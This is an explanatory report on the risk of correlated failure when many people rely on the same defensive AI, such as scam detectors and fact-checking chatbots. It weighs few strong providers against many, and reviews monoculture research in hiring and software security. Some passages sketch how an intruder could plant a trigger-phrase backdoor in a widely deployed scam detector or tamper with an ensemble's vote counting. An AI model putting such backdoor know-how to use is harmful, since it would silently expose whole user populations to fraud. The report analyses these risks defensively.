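# Correlated failure when a whole population relies on the same defensive AI

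## What a shared defensive AI is and how its failures become correlated

A defensive AI is an AI system that people use to judge claims, spot manipulation or fraud, and get advice on what to believe. Examples include a scam detector on a phone and a chatbot that someone asks whether a news story is true. The organisation that trains, updates and runs a defensive AI is its provider. One provider can serve hundreds of millions of people with the same model, and those people then share the model's mistakes. Engineers call failures correlated when several systems or users fail together more often than they would by chance. A defensive AI that makes each user harder to deceive might also make it possible to deceive all of them at once.

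### Defensive AI in use and on the drawing board

Scam warnings are the clearest example of a shared defensive AI. Google says in *Staying One Step Ahead* that Android phones block or flag over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. One of the features behind that figure, Scam Detection, runs a language model on the phone and shows a warning during a call if the caller's speech fits a pattern common in fraud. Google warns on its help page, *Use Scam Detection*, that the feature will not catch every scam call. Google has since announced an opt-in mode in which cloud-based models assess text conversations with unknown senders (Pogorelec, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, 2026). Meta (2026) has described a similar feature for WhatsApp, Scam Alert, which is now in limited beta. The phone downloads a small model that classifies messages from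 strangers, and Meta trained that model on scam conversations that users had reported.

Chatbots do much the same job for factual claims. On the social network X, users can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (2026) reports a median of only 44 impressions per reply, so Grok's reach comes mainly from giving separate answers to a very large number of people. Beyond X, the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news audiences found that weekly use of chatbots for news had grown from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford. The Decoder reported from the same survey that a third of these users check the reliability of news sources with chatbots.

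*Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes more ambitious tools. Rhetoric highlighting would mark misleading passages while a person reads. The software would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the works it cites, run classifiers to detect techniques such as selective quotation, and choose which findings to highlight. Reliability tracking would collect public figures' past statements, compare their factual claims with primary sources and their predictions with later events, and attach a warning to figures with a bad record.

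A companion piece, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), describes assistants for personal decisions. These "angels on the shoulder" are meant to help people act in ways they would endorse on reflection. The most active, the guardian angel, would monitor a user's mail, chats and documents and intervene before the user did something regrettable, with anything from a faint visual cue to an explicit warning. Forethought calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate their users "fallen angels".

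Cost favours sharing such tools. Forethought roughly estimates that highlighting an hour's worth of reading would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds, at December 2025 prices. Few people would pay that for a private analysis, but one analysis shared by all readers of a popular article costs almost nothing per reader. Those readers then all get the same errors. Personal assistants may also share errors, because a million of them, each tuned to its owner, can all be built from one base model, the large pretrained model from which providers make more specialised or personal versions.

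### Blind spots, backdoors and biases

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a system reliably errs, though nobody intended it to. Meta's scam model learns from user reports, so if victims of a new fraud are too embarrassed to report it, the training data will lack it and every phone running the model will fail to flag the fraud. An incident in June 2025 may have involved a blind spot, although one incident cannot establish that the error was reliable. During the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew over 6.8 million views on X, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented incorrect fact-checks by Grok.

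A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately plants to appear only under chosen conditions. For example, an intruder could train a scam detector to pass any message that contains a certain odd phrase. Routine tests would not include the phrase, so the detector would look sound. Once the next update delivered it to every user, the intruder could write to all of them without triggering a warning.

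Meta's precautions for Scam Alert show how hard this is to rule out. The company enters each model version in a public log before any phone can download it, publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and has built the download process so that it cannot choose which user receives which version. Everyone gets the same file, apart from test groups, to which phones assign themselves at random. These measures are good protection against someone sending a doctored model to a particular journalist, but much weaker protection against a doctored model that goes to everybody, because that file would match the log. Outside researchers might still find the fault in the published weights, although a trigger known only to its author may be very hard to find.

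A system is biased if its judgements consistently lean in one direction. Forethought proposes measuring bias with "flip tests", which swap the organisation or ideology attached to each position in an otherwise fixed scenario and check whether the verdict changes. If an update made a chatbot slightly more sceptical of its provider's critics, each answer could still be true, and no single user would have grounds for complaint. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, observe that most users of language models rely on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these can shift beliefs across a whole population in the same direction. DoNews, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT alone has over 1.2 billion weekly users (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Human advisers are biased too, but in different directions, so their biases partly cancel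 out.

Separate systems can also fail together because of a common cause, such as shared training data, that produces the same failure in several of them. An attacker may also benefit from transfer, which is when an attack developed against one model works on another. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a common source in data on 3 million job applicants, whose 4 million applications were all screened by algorithms from the same vendor. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. Some of them may have been weak candidates for every job, so the figure counts identical outcomes, not identical errors. If a manipulative message gets past ten defensive AIs, however, all ten have erred.

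### Average failure and joint failure

A system's average failure rate doesn't show how its failures are distributed across people. Suppose 10 million people believe whatever their defensive AI lets through, and each system misses 1% of manipulative messages.

If all 10 million people use one system, a given message has a 1% chance of fooling everybody and a 99% chance of fooling nobody, so the expected number of victims is 100,000. Suppose instead that ten systems serve a million people each and their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The expected number of victims is still 100,000 (10 × 1% × 1 million), but the distribution around that average is very different.

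| Victims of a given message | One shared system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 90.4% |
| 1 million | 0% | 9.1% |
| 2 million | 0% | 0.4% |
| 3 to 5 million | 0% | 0.01% |
| 6 million or more | 1% | 0.00000002% |

The last figure, about 2 in 10 billion, follows from the binomial formula. There are 210 ways to pick six systems out of ten, and each has a probability of 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁴; seven or more misses add less than 1% to the total. If manipulators tried a thousand different messages a year, the single system would fail for the entire population about ten times a year. With ten systems, about 96 of the messages would fool at least one group of users, but a message would fool a majority about once in five million years.

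The figure of five million years is not believable, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent, which is rarely true of real systems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic test by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a high correlation between the forecasting errors of different AI models.

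A small common cause is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose that one message in a thousand exploits a gap that all ten systems share, while each system still misses 1% of messages overall. The chance that all ten miss the same message is then about 1 in 1,000. That is a tenth of the risk with a single system, but about five million times the estimate for a majority failure with independent errors. The usual measure of this dependence is error correlation, which runs from 0 if two systems' errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If two systems each miss a share *p* of messages and their error correlation is *r*, both miss the same message with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). In the example, *r* is only about 0.1, yet a double miss is eleven times as likely as it would be with independent errors.

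A single system that fools everyone or no one is also an extreme case. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that firms regularly experiment with the algorithms they deploy and that one algorithm can give different outputs on different occasions. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question may get different answers.

### When joint failure does more harm

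If a fraudster takes $100 from each victim, the expected loss is $10 million per message with either one shared system or ten independent ones, so the choice hardly matters except to an insurer. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of victims. For example, if doubling the number of victims quadruples the harm, the expected harm is about nine times as high with one system as with ten.

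Votes behave this way because they have a threshold. A false story that misleads a small minority of voters usually changes nothing, while one that misleads most of them decides the result. Whether ten independent systems are safer than one depends on how high the threshold is. If deceiving one million voters out of ten million would tip the race, ten systems are worse, because the chance that at least one of them misses a given message is 9.6%, against 1% for the single system. Ten systems are better only if tipping the race takes more than a million voters. At two million, the chance that at least two of them miss the message is 0.4%, against 1% for the single system. Ten systems are also worse wherever a single victim is enough, as when one employee opens a malicious file and exposes a whole firm.

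A joint failure does more harm when it leads to decisions that can't be reversed. People who believe a false claim about a product can change their minds next week, but a population that consents to a war or grants someone emergency powers because of a false claim may not get a second chance. Correction also depends on someone noticing the error. If ten million people are split evenly among ten systems and one system fails, nine million still have tools that flag the message, and some of them will say so. If everyone relies on the same system and it fails, there is no conflicting verdict to make anyone suspicious.

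### Spreading people out and asking for second opinions

Diversity can mean two different arrangements. Each person can rely on one system while their neighbours rely on others. Or each person can consult several systems and weigh the answers. An ensemble automates this weighing by combining the judgements of several models into one system.

Dividing people among different systems makes a joint failure less likely, but it makes no individual safer, because each person still faces a 1% miss rate. Consulting several systems does protect the individual: someone who follows the majority of three independent systems is fooled by about 0.03% of messages instead of 1%. But if all 10 million people consult the same three, the same messages still fool everyone, though less often. A flaw common to the three, or a fault in the software that combines their answers, affects the whole population.

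Hedden and Raghavan compared these arrangements in simulations of hiring. Each of 1,000 candidates had a hidden true value, which firms could estimate only with random error. When all firms used one shared estimate, they hired the weakest group. Firms with their own independent estimates did clearly better, and firms that all used the average of those estimates did best, because every decision used all the available information. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical, since someone has to pay for all the separate estimates. They also measured the average quality of the people hired, which is the wrong measure for anyone who mainly fears the rare day when everything fails together.

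Some users already spread across different chatbots without a plan, but not at random. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true for Perplexity. A flaw in either chatbot would therefore mainly affect one political camp, which is worse for an election than the same number of victims scattered across the electorate.

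The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and flatly contradicted each other on 13.6%. A contradiction is a useful warning to people who consult both, but it does not settle which chatbot is right. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found closer agreement in a sample of 600 requests. Where a Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Such agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy the more correlated the systems' errors are, because two systems with the same blind spot will also agree.

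### Monoculture and three responses to it

This kind of uniformity is called a monoculture, a farming term for a field or region with a single crop. A single crop is cheap to plant and harvest, but one disease can destroy all of it. Ireland's dependence on one variety of potato helped to turn a blight into the famine of the 1840s. Computer security borrowed the term for networks in which every machine runs the same software and so has the same vulnerabilities, and a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance made the comparison well known. In a defensive AI monoculture, everyone relies on one system or on systems that err alike, so ten brands with the same blind spots still count as a monoculture. In a polyculture, different people rely on different systems. Hedden and Raghavan caution against settling the matter by a quick analogy with crops, and writers on AI have drawn three different conclusions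 from the analogy.

One position is that people should rely on a few strong providers, because a few very good systems will make fewer mistakes and their faults will be easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan lend support to this position by concluding that critics have overstated the dangers of monoculture.

A rival position is that people should spread over many independent providers, even if this loses some accuracy. Its theoretical starting point is a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the model as showing that a shared scoring rule can leave society worse off than noisier independent judgements, even when the shared rule looks best to each user.

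Others think people should rely less on any AI for their beliefs. This view draws on experiments in AI persuasion and on Guingrich and colleagues' concern about "belief offloading", in which people let a chatbot form and maintain their beliefs for them.

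## The case for a few strong providers

Much of the work of protecting people from manipulation costs the same whether it serves a thousand people or a billion. Someone has to train the model, pay specialists to attack it before criminals do, and guard the servers that send out updates. Suppose that doing this well costs $50 million a year. A provider with 500 million users can cover that with 10 cents from each of them. If fifty providers divide the same users equally, each needs $5 per user to do work of the same quality. Supporters of a few strong providers expect that most of the fifty would spend less, leaving their users with weaker models and worse-guarded servers.

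### Advantages of size

A large provider has more information as well as more money. Suppose a new fraud reaches one user in 100,000 each day, and one in a hundred of those people reports it. A provider with 500 million users receives about 50 reports on the first day, enough to see a pattern. A provider with 10 million users receives about one, which is too few. Small providers could close much of this gap by pooling their reports. But their models would then all learn from the same data, which would give them a common cause of failure.

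A large provider that finds a gap can also close it for all its users with one update. Fifty providers would each have to hear about the gap, reproduce it and ship a fix, and fraudsters could keep targeting users of the slowest.

Size also attracts attackers. A gap in a system with 500 million users is worth up to fifty times as much to a fraudster as a gap in one with 10 million, so a well-run gang would spend more looking for it. The large provider's users are safer only if its extra spending on defence achieves more than the attackers' extra spending, which doesn't follow from the fact that more users share the cost.

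Auditing is easier when there are fewer systems to examine. Suppose auditors can check 50,000 answers, and a bias shows up in one answer in a thousand. With one system, they can expect to find about 50 biased answers, which they can use to work out what triggers the bias. If they split their time evenly among fifty systems with the same fault, they can expect to find one biased answer from each, with a 37% chance of finding none in any given system.

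Hedden and Raghavan give a different reason why a monoculture might be easier to audit. When all firms use one hiring algorithm, its ranking directly determines who gets a job, so discrimination is easier to trace. When firms use many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first. This reason is weaker for defensive AI, because whether a message fools someone depends only on the system that person consults. Auditing fifty scam detectors would take more time than auditing one, but auditors wouldn't have to work out how the detectors interact.

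### Hedden and Raghavan on hiring

Hedden and Raghavan test the usual complaints about monoculture one by one, mostly using hiring as their example. Raghavan defends monoculture although he co-wrote the 2021 model that many of its critics cite.

Hedden and Raghavan dispute the best-known complaint about monoculture, which is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, someone rejected by one firm will be rejected by all of them. They argue that the number of jobs is fixed, so if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job however many algorithms there are. With a single algorithm, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second, because the winner is no longer available. Having many algorithms doesn't guarantee a good candidate a job either. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second can still miss out if each firm has a different favourite.

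A second group of complaints is about how people try to improve their chances. When every firm uses the same algorithm, candidates have only one to study, and they might learn to raise their scores without getting better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates could do the same under polyculture by choosing one firm and studying its algorithm. They add that an average of many scores is harder to game, since a trick that raises one algorithm's score barely changes the average.

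They concede more on information. If the shared algorithm is no better than each of the algorithms it replaces, a monoculture makes worse choices than a polyculture, and it may also be too slow to try unfamiliar candidates. Their main answer is to use an ensemble of algorithms, which performed best in their simulation of 1,000 candidates.

The candidates' true values came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every estimate added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms in an ordinary monoculture shared one such estimate per candidate, while firms in an ensemble monoculture shared the average of the estimates that firms in a polyculture would have had.

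Hedden and Raghavan ran the simulation in two forms. In one, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, all firms hired at once, each with ten jobs to fill, and candidates had preferences among firms. They scored each result from 0 (the worst possible group of hires) to 1 (the best) and averaged the scores over 1,000 runs. For every number of firms, the ensemble monoculture scored highest, polyculture slightly lower, and ordinary monoculture somewhat lower still.

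Pooling works better because independent errors cancel. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so if 25 firms each make an estimate with a typical error of 0.5, the average of all 25 has a typical error of 0.1. The polyculture has the same 25 estimates, but each firm sees only its own, so it makes its hires using an estimate with a typical error of 0.5.

Polyculture comes close anyway because the firms compete for the same people. In an ordinary monoculture, the 25th firm to choose takes the 25th name on the common list. In a polyculture, that firm takes the best remaining name on its own list, which is often near the top. A good candidate whom one firm underrates also has 24 other chances.

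All this assumes independent errors. If the estimates have a noise level of 0.5 and any two have an error correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates has a typical error of 0.5 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit:

| Estimates in the average | Typical error if *r* = 0 | Typical error if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
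| 25 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Hedden and Raghavan point out that real algorithms make correlated errors because they often learn from overlapping data, and they treat this as an argument against polyculture. It is also an argument against the ensemble, because the ensemble is made up of the same estimates.

Hedden and Raghavan's doubts about the cost of pooling also apply here. They give the example of one algorithm that uses a personality test and another that uses candidates' social media. A central designer might not find it worthwhile to include both, because each adds little once the other is there. Twenty-five independent estimates would take 25 teams with their own data and models, so a monoculture that pools them would still depend on many different suppliers.

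### Self-interest and the factor of two

Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage. If all of a firm's rivals use the same algorithm, the firm can look for information the algorithm lacks and hire good candidates they overlook. A monoculture can therefore last only if its algorithm is accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. By the same reasoning, people who would benefit from a second scam detector will get one, and a provider that catches scams the market leader misses will win customers.

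Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make choices that leave them all worse off, but they left open how large the loss could be. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that firms choosing in their own interest lose at most half of what they could have achieved together.

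In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a candidate is worth the same to every firm, but no firm knows how much. Each firm chooses a private or shared source of advice and receives a ranking of the candidates. Firms that choose the same shared source get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no firm could gain by changing only its own source. The price of anarchy is the best total value the firms could achieve divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. The researchers showed that this ratio is never more than 2.

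The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible set of choices. When a firm's turn comes at the equilibrium, the candidate it would hire under the best choices is either already hired by an earlier firm or still free.

- If the candidates whom earlier firms have already hired make up at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half of the best, because all those people have jobs at the equilibrium too.
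- Otherwise, more than half of the best total lies in candidates who are still free. Each firm could have switched to the source it would use under the best choices. It would then have hired either the same candidate or someone whom that source ranks higher. At an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so on average the firms must already be doing at least this well, and their total is again at least half of the best.

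No lower limit is possible. Kleinberg and colleagues describe firms hiring from a large pool in which only two candidates have any value, one slightly more than the other. One shared source always ranks the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Another ranks both good candidates near the top. If all the firms use the second source, they hire both good candidates, but if they all use the first, they will almost certainly hire only one. Yet no firm using the first source would gain by switching alone, because it would be no more likely to get the second-best candidate than it already is to get the best. Both arrangements are monocultures, so the loss comes from settling on the wrong shared source, not from a lack of diversity.

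The proof assumes a condition that Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastic consistency. For any two candidates, a source must be at least as likely to rank the better one higher as to rank it lower, whatever the rest of its ranking. Ordinary random noise meets this condition, but a systematic bias can break it. If the right order is sometimes less likely than the wrong one, but always at least (1 − *δ*) times as likely, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − *δ*)². That is 5 when *δ* is 0.5 and 101 when *δ* is 0.9. With no restriction on the sources, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. In an extreme case they constructed, ten firms all choose a shared source and get a total value of 10, when their private sources would have given them almost 55.

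### From hiring to defence

The reply about a fixed number of jobs doesn't carry over to defensive AI. When a hiring algorithm wrongly passes over one candidate, another gets the job. When a scam detector misses a message, nobody else becomes safer, and one message can fool any number of people. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that in some fields the number of people shut out isn't fixed. They give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, so a strict monoculture of juries probably would shut more people out. They expect competition to soften the effect, because nobody would watch a ceremony that repeats the last one. Scam detectors lack this pressure to differ, because their users want the right verdict even if everyone else gets the same one.

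The simulation's result also changes when applied to scam detection, partly in favour of a few strong providers. Polyculture beat ordinary monoculture in the simulation because firms were competing for the same candidates. People don't compete for verdicts, so dividing them among equally good scam detectors doesn't improve the average verdict, and only pooling the detectors' verdicts does. Someone who cares only about the average should therefore want an ensemble, and a large provider is well placed to pay for one.

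The reply about gaming is weaker in this setting. A job seeker needs only one job, so they might do equally well by studying one firm's algorithm or the algorithm that all firms share. But a fraudster wants as many victims as possible, and learning to beat a system that everyone uses exposes fifty times as many people as learning to beat one of fifty equally popular systems.

Competition may also do less to correct a defensive AI's mistakes than a hiring algorithm's. A firm that spots a candidate the algorithm overlooked gets a good employee right away. Someone who pays for a second, independent detector benefits only on the rare day when the main one fails. If a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost each user $100, the second detector saves its owner at most $1 a year on average. Its owner could also warn other people, but few people would buy one for that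 reason. Newspapers, banks and election officials have more reason to pay for independent checks, because catching what everyone else missed is worth a lot to them.

Users sometimes leave a provider in large numbers. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of data from the analytics company Sensor Tower, reports that removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose to roughly 200% above their average in March 2026, after its developer, OpenAI, made an agreement with the Department of War. Many of those users appeared to switch to Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. But they were reacting to a well-publicised contract, and users have no reason to leave over a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

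The factor of two is not very reassuring here, even ignoring the differences between hiring and defence. It limits how much of a benefit people can lose, but a small proportional loss of benefit can mean a large increase in harm. Suppose 99% of people see through a false story under one arrangement and 50% under another. The number of people protected differs by less than a factor of two, but 50 times as many are deceived under the second.

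Attackers also look for the inputs on which the consistency condition fails. If a detector with a backdoor passes marked messages 99 times out of 100, the wrong verdict on them is 99 times as likely as the right one. The formula for biased sources then gives a limit of about 10,000, which rules out almost nothing.

The ensemble still has a weakness, because a single operator runs it. Suppose a provider combines 25 independent detectors, each of which misses 1% of manipulative messages, and follows the majority vote. The chance that 13 or more miss the same message is less than one in a billion billion. Even a one-in-a-million chance that an intruder or a dishonest employee has tampered with the software that counts the votes would be a far larger risk, and adding more detectors would not reduce it.

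Changes that a provider makes in good faith pass through the same channel. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported that visits from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in one month while visits from other AI platforms held steady. The publication thought a change to the model was the likely cause. If so, one company's adjustment sharply reduced the number of people its chatbot sent to the websites measured.

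Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a monoculture could regain some of the benefits of diversity through randomisation or personalisation. A provider could train ten versions of its detector and give each user one at random. This needn't undo the kind of safeguard Meta has built against targeted tampering with Scam Alert, as long as all ten versions appear in the public log and each phone makes its own random choice. Versions from one provider would probably still share many blind spots, and one intruder could tamper with all of them.

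### How concentrated chatbot use is

No good figures exist for the share of fact-checking or scam detection that each provider handles, so this report uses shares of chatbot use instead. These depend heavily on how use is measured. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), from the marketing agency Momentic, tabulates Similarweb's estimates of web visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers an estimate that also includes sessions on mobile apps. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's shares of users. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports a survey of US adults, who could name more than one chatbot. The table gives the results in that order.

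| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits to seven assistants, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Web and app sessions on six services, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Share of users, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

On Momentic's figures, two randomly chosen visits had a 40% chance of going to the same assistant in October 2026, down from 56% a year earlier. On the session figures in EconoTimes, the chance is about two thirds. On either estimate, most people who use chatbots use one of a few, and a single provider may account for more than half of all use.

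National figures matter more for elections, and some are more lopsided. Momentic puts ChatGPT's share of web visits at 68.2% in the United Kingdom and 62.9% in the United States, while Gemini is slightly ahead in Italy. Large parts of each population don't use chatbots. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD.AI team, estimates that 28% of people in the countries it covers visited the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude websites in January 2026. The estimate leaves out people who use only the apps, but it suggests that a flaw in one chatbot would directly reach a minority of voters in most countries.

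Overall usage shares can also be a poor guide to defensive use. Grok receives only 1.9% of the web visits that Momentic counts, yet it is the chatbot that users of X can tag under a doubtful post. Google's scam detector may be the only one most Android phone owners ever encounter.

Defaults of this kind and bundling, in which a company builds its assistant into products people already use, are major causes of concentration. Huang attributes Gemini's growth partly to its place in Android and other Google services. Google also shows AI-written summaries on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, and 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Bundling has made chatbot use less concentrated for now by helping Gemini take share from ChatGPT. But it favours the very few companies that already own an operating system or a search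 engine.

Compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, also limits the number of strong providers. Training one of the strongest models takes so many chips that only a handful of organisations can afford it, and everyone else has to build on what those organisations sell or give away.

Concentration has still fallen. ChatGPT's share of app use dropped from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to data from the analytics company Apptopia reported by Fortune (2026). Claude's share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026, according to Momentic. The gains went mostly to other large companies, as supporters of a few strong providers would hope.

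Open-weight models could let much smaller organizations become providers. Their developers publish the weights, so a charity or a newspaper could download one and adapt it into a scam detector without paying to train a model from scratch. But a hundred such detectors might still be built on a handful of base models and so share many of the same blind spots.

Falling prices also help small providers. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Forethought expected that highlighting misleading passages in an hour's worth of reading would cost at least a dollar at December 2025 prices. At Epoch AI's rate, it could cost as little as 8 cents a year later. Many more people could then afford a private analysis, and there would be less reason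 to share one. But cheaper models don't make security staff cheaper or bring a small provider more reports of new frauds. Fraudsters also get better models every year, so a provider that can afford only last year's quality may still fall behind them.

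## The case for many independent providers

Supporters of many providers accept that some would be weaker than the market leader, but think the population would still be safer because a flaw in one system would reach fewer people. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this case about Microsoft, whose Windows operating system had over 97% of its market by one estimate.

### Shared weaknesses in software

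Geer and his six co-authors, who all worked in computer security, saw two ways an attack could harm a whole society. An attacker can hit a single indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, but a society can protect such a target by spending heavily on it. An attacker can also start a cascade, in which each infected computer infects others. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly through Windows computers because nearly all those computers had the same vulnerabilities.

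Spare computers help when a machine breaks down by chance, but they don't stop a cascade, because a worm that can enter the first machine can also enter the spare. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that rivals needed to make compatible products, since customers who depend on Microsoft's file formats aren't free to switch. A similar rule for defensive AI might require phone makers to let any provider's scam detector read incoming messages.

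The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned against Microsoft's dominance since the 1990s, published the report but said its authors had reached their conclusions independently. Part of their complaint was about patching. When the Slammer worm struck, a fix for the hole it used had existed for six months, but many users hadn't installed it. Chatbot providers have an advantage because they can change a model on their own servers without waiting for users to act.

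Some security writers thought the danger was overstated. Ranum (2005), who had helped to develop early firewalls, called the idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous" in a mailing-list post and complained about the cost of administering varied systems. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) largely accepted Ranum's main objection, even though he had co-written the 2003 report. Two computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers, at most about 1% of the more than a billion it could have infected. In notes from a debate on the subject, the blogger cdevers (2004) recorded the reply that Ranum had too much faith in the diversity of Windows software.

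People who share a defensive AI also have other protection, which varies from person to person. A bank may stop one person's suspicious transfer, and a relative may object to another's. But two phones that run the same detector on the same message differ less, so they are more likely to fail together. And many people have nothing but a chatbot to consult about whether a politician really said something.

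The critics also complained about cost. In a printed exchange with Geer, *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Microsoft's Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft despite the risk of a design fault, because every extra type needs its own parts and maintenance. The analyst firm RedMonk added that a company with two operating systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. This is less of a problem for individual users of defensive AI, because someone who uses one scam detector needn't know anything about the others. Most of the extra cost would fall on the providers.

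Schneier also thought that two systems were little better than one, and contrasted them with South American potatoes, whose diversity comes from hundreds of varieties. If each provider's share were capped at 50%, one flaw could still reach half the population. To limit every flaw to 5% of the population, a country would need at least twenty providers with no flaws in common.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposes a compromise of keeping the monoculture but adding automated diversity. For example, software can arrange its memory differently on each computer, so that an attack that depends on one arrangement fails on most machines. This gives some of the protection of diversity without requiring many separate programs, but it does not protect against an error in the program's logic, because every copy contains it.

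### When the better tool makes everyone worse off

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a monoculture can do harm even without a rare disaster such as a worm or a crop disease. Firms in their model hire in random order, as in the model behind the factor of two, but there are only two firms, with one job each. Each firm can use its own private ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from an algorithm that both can buy.

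An invented example shows how the firms can go wrong. Suppose one candidate in a pool of thousands is a star, worth 100 to either firm, and the rest are worth nothing. Each firm's interviewer ranks the star first half the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When an interviewer or the algorithm doesn't rank the star first, the star could be anywhere on the list, so the second-ranked candidate is almost never the star. The two interviewers make independent errors, but if both firms buy the algorithm's ranking, they get the same list.

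- If both firms rely on interviewers, they miss the star only when both interviewers do, which is 25% of the time. The firms gain 75 between them on average, or 37.5 each.
- If one firm switches to the algorithm, they miss the star only 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). The firm that switched now gains 52.5 on average, and its rival 32.5.
- If the rival switches too, both firms have the same list, and they hire the star only when the algorithm ranks it first. They gain 70 between them, or 35 each.

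| A firm's average gain | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an interviewer | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5 | 35 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then gains 35, but would have gained 37.5 if neither had bought it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

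Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the private rankings are, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list. In their example, a committee filling two posts should then hire its first choice and rank the others afresh, instead of hiring its original runner-up. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are then left.

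The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the interviewers. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm would rather use its own interviewer, because an independent opinion is useful. As the algorithm gradually improves, the firm reaches a point where it has no preference. In the invented example, this happens when the algorithm finds the star two thirds of the time, and the firm then gains 33.3 either way. But it would gain 37.5 if both firms used interviewers, because its rival would be less likely to take the star first. If the algorithm is slightly better than this, both firms buy it and end up worse off than if both had used interviewers.

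The trap arises only if the algorithm is better than the interviewers by an amount within a certain range. In the invented case, it must find the star between 67% and 75% of the time. Above 75%, two firms that share the algorithm do better than two that use interviewers. Hedden and Raghavan describe the loss in the 2021 model as modest and say it depends on particular conditions.

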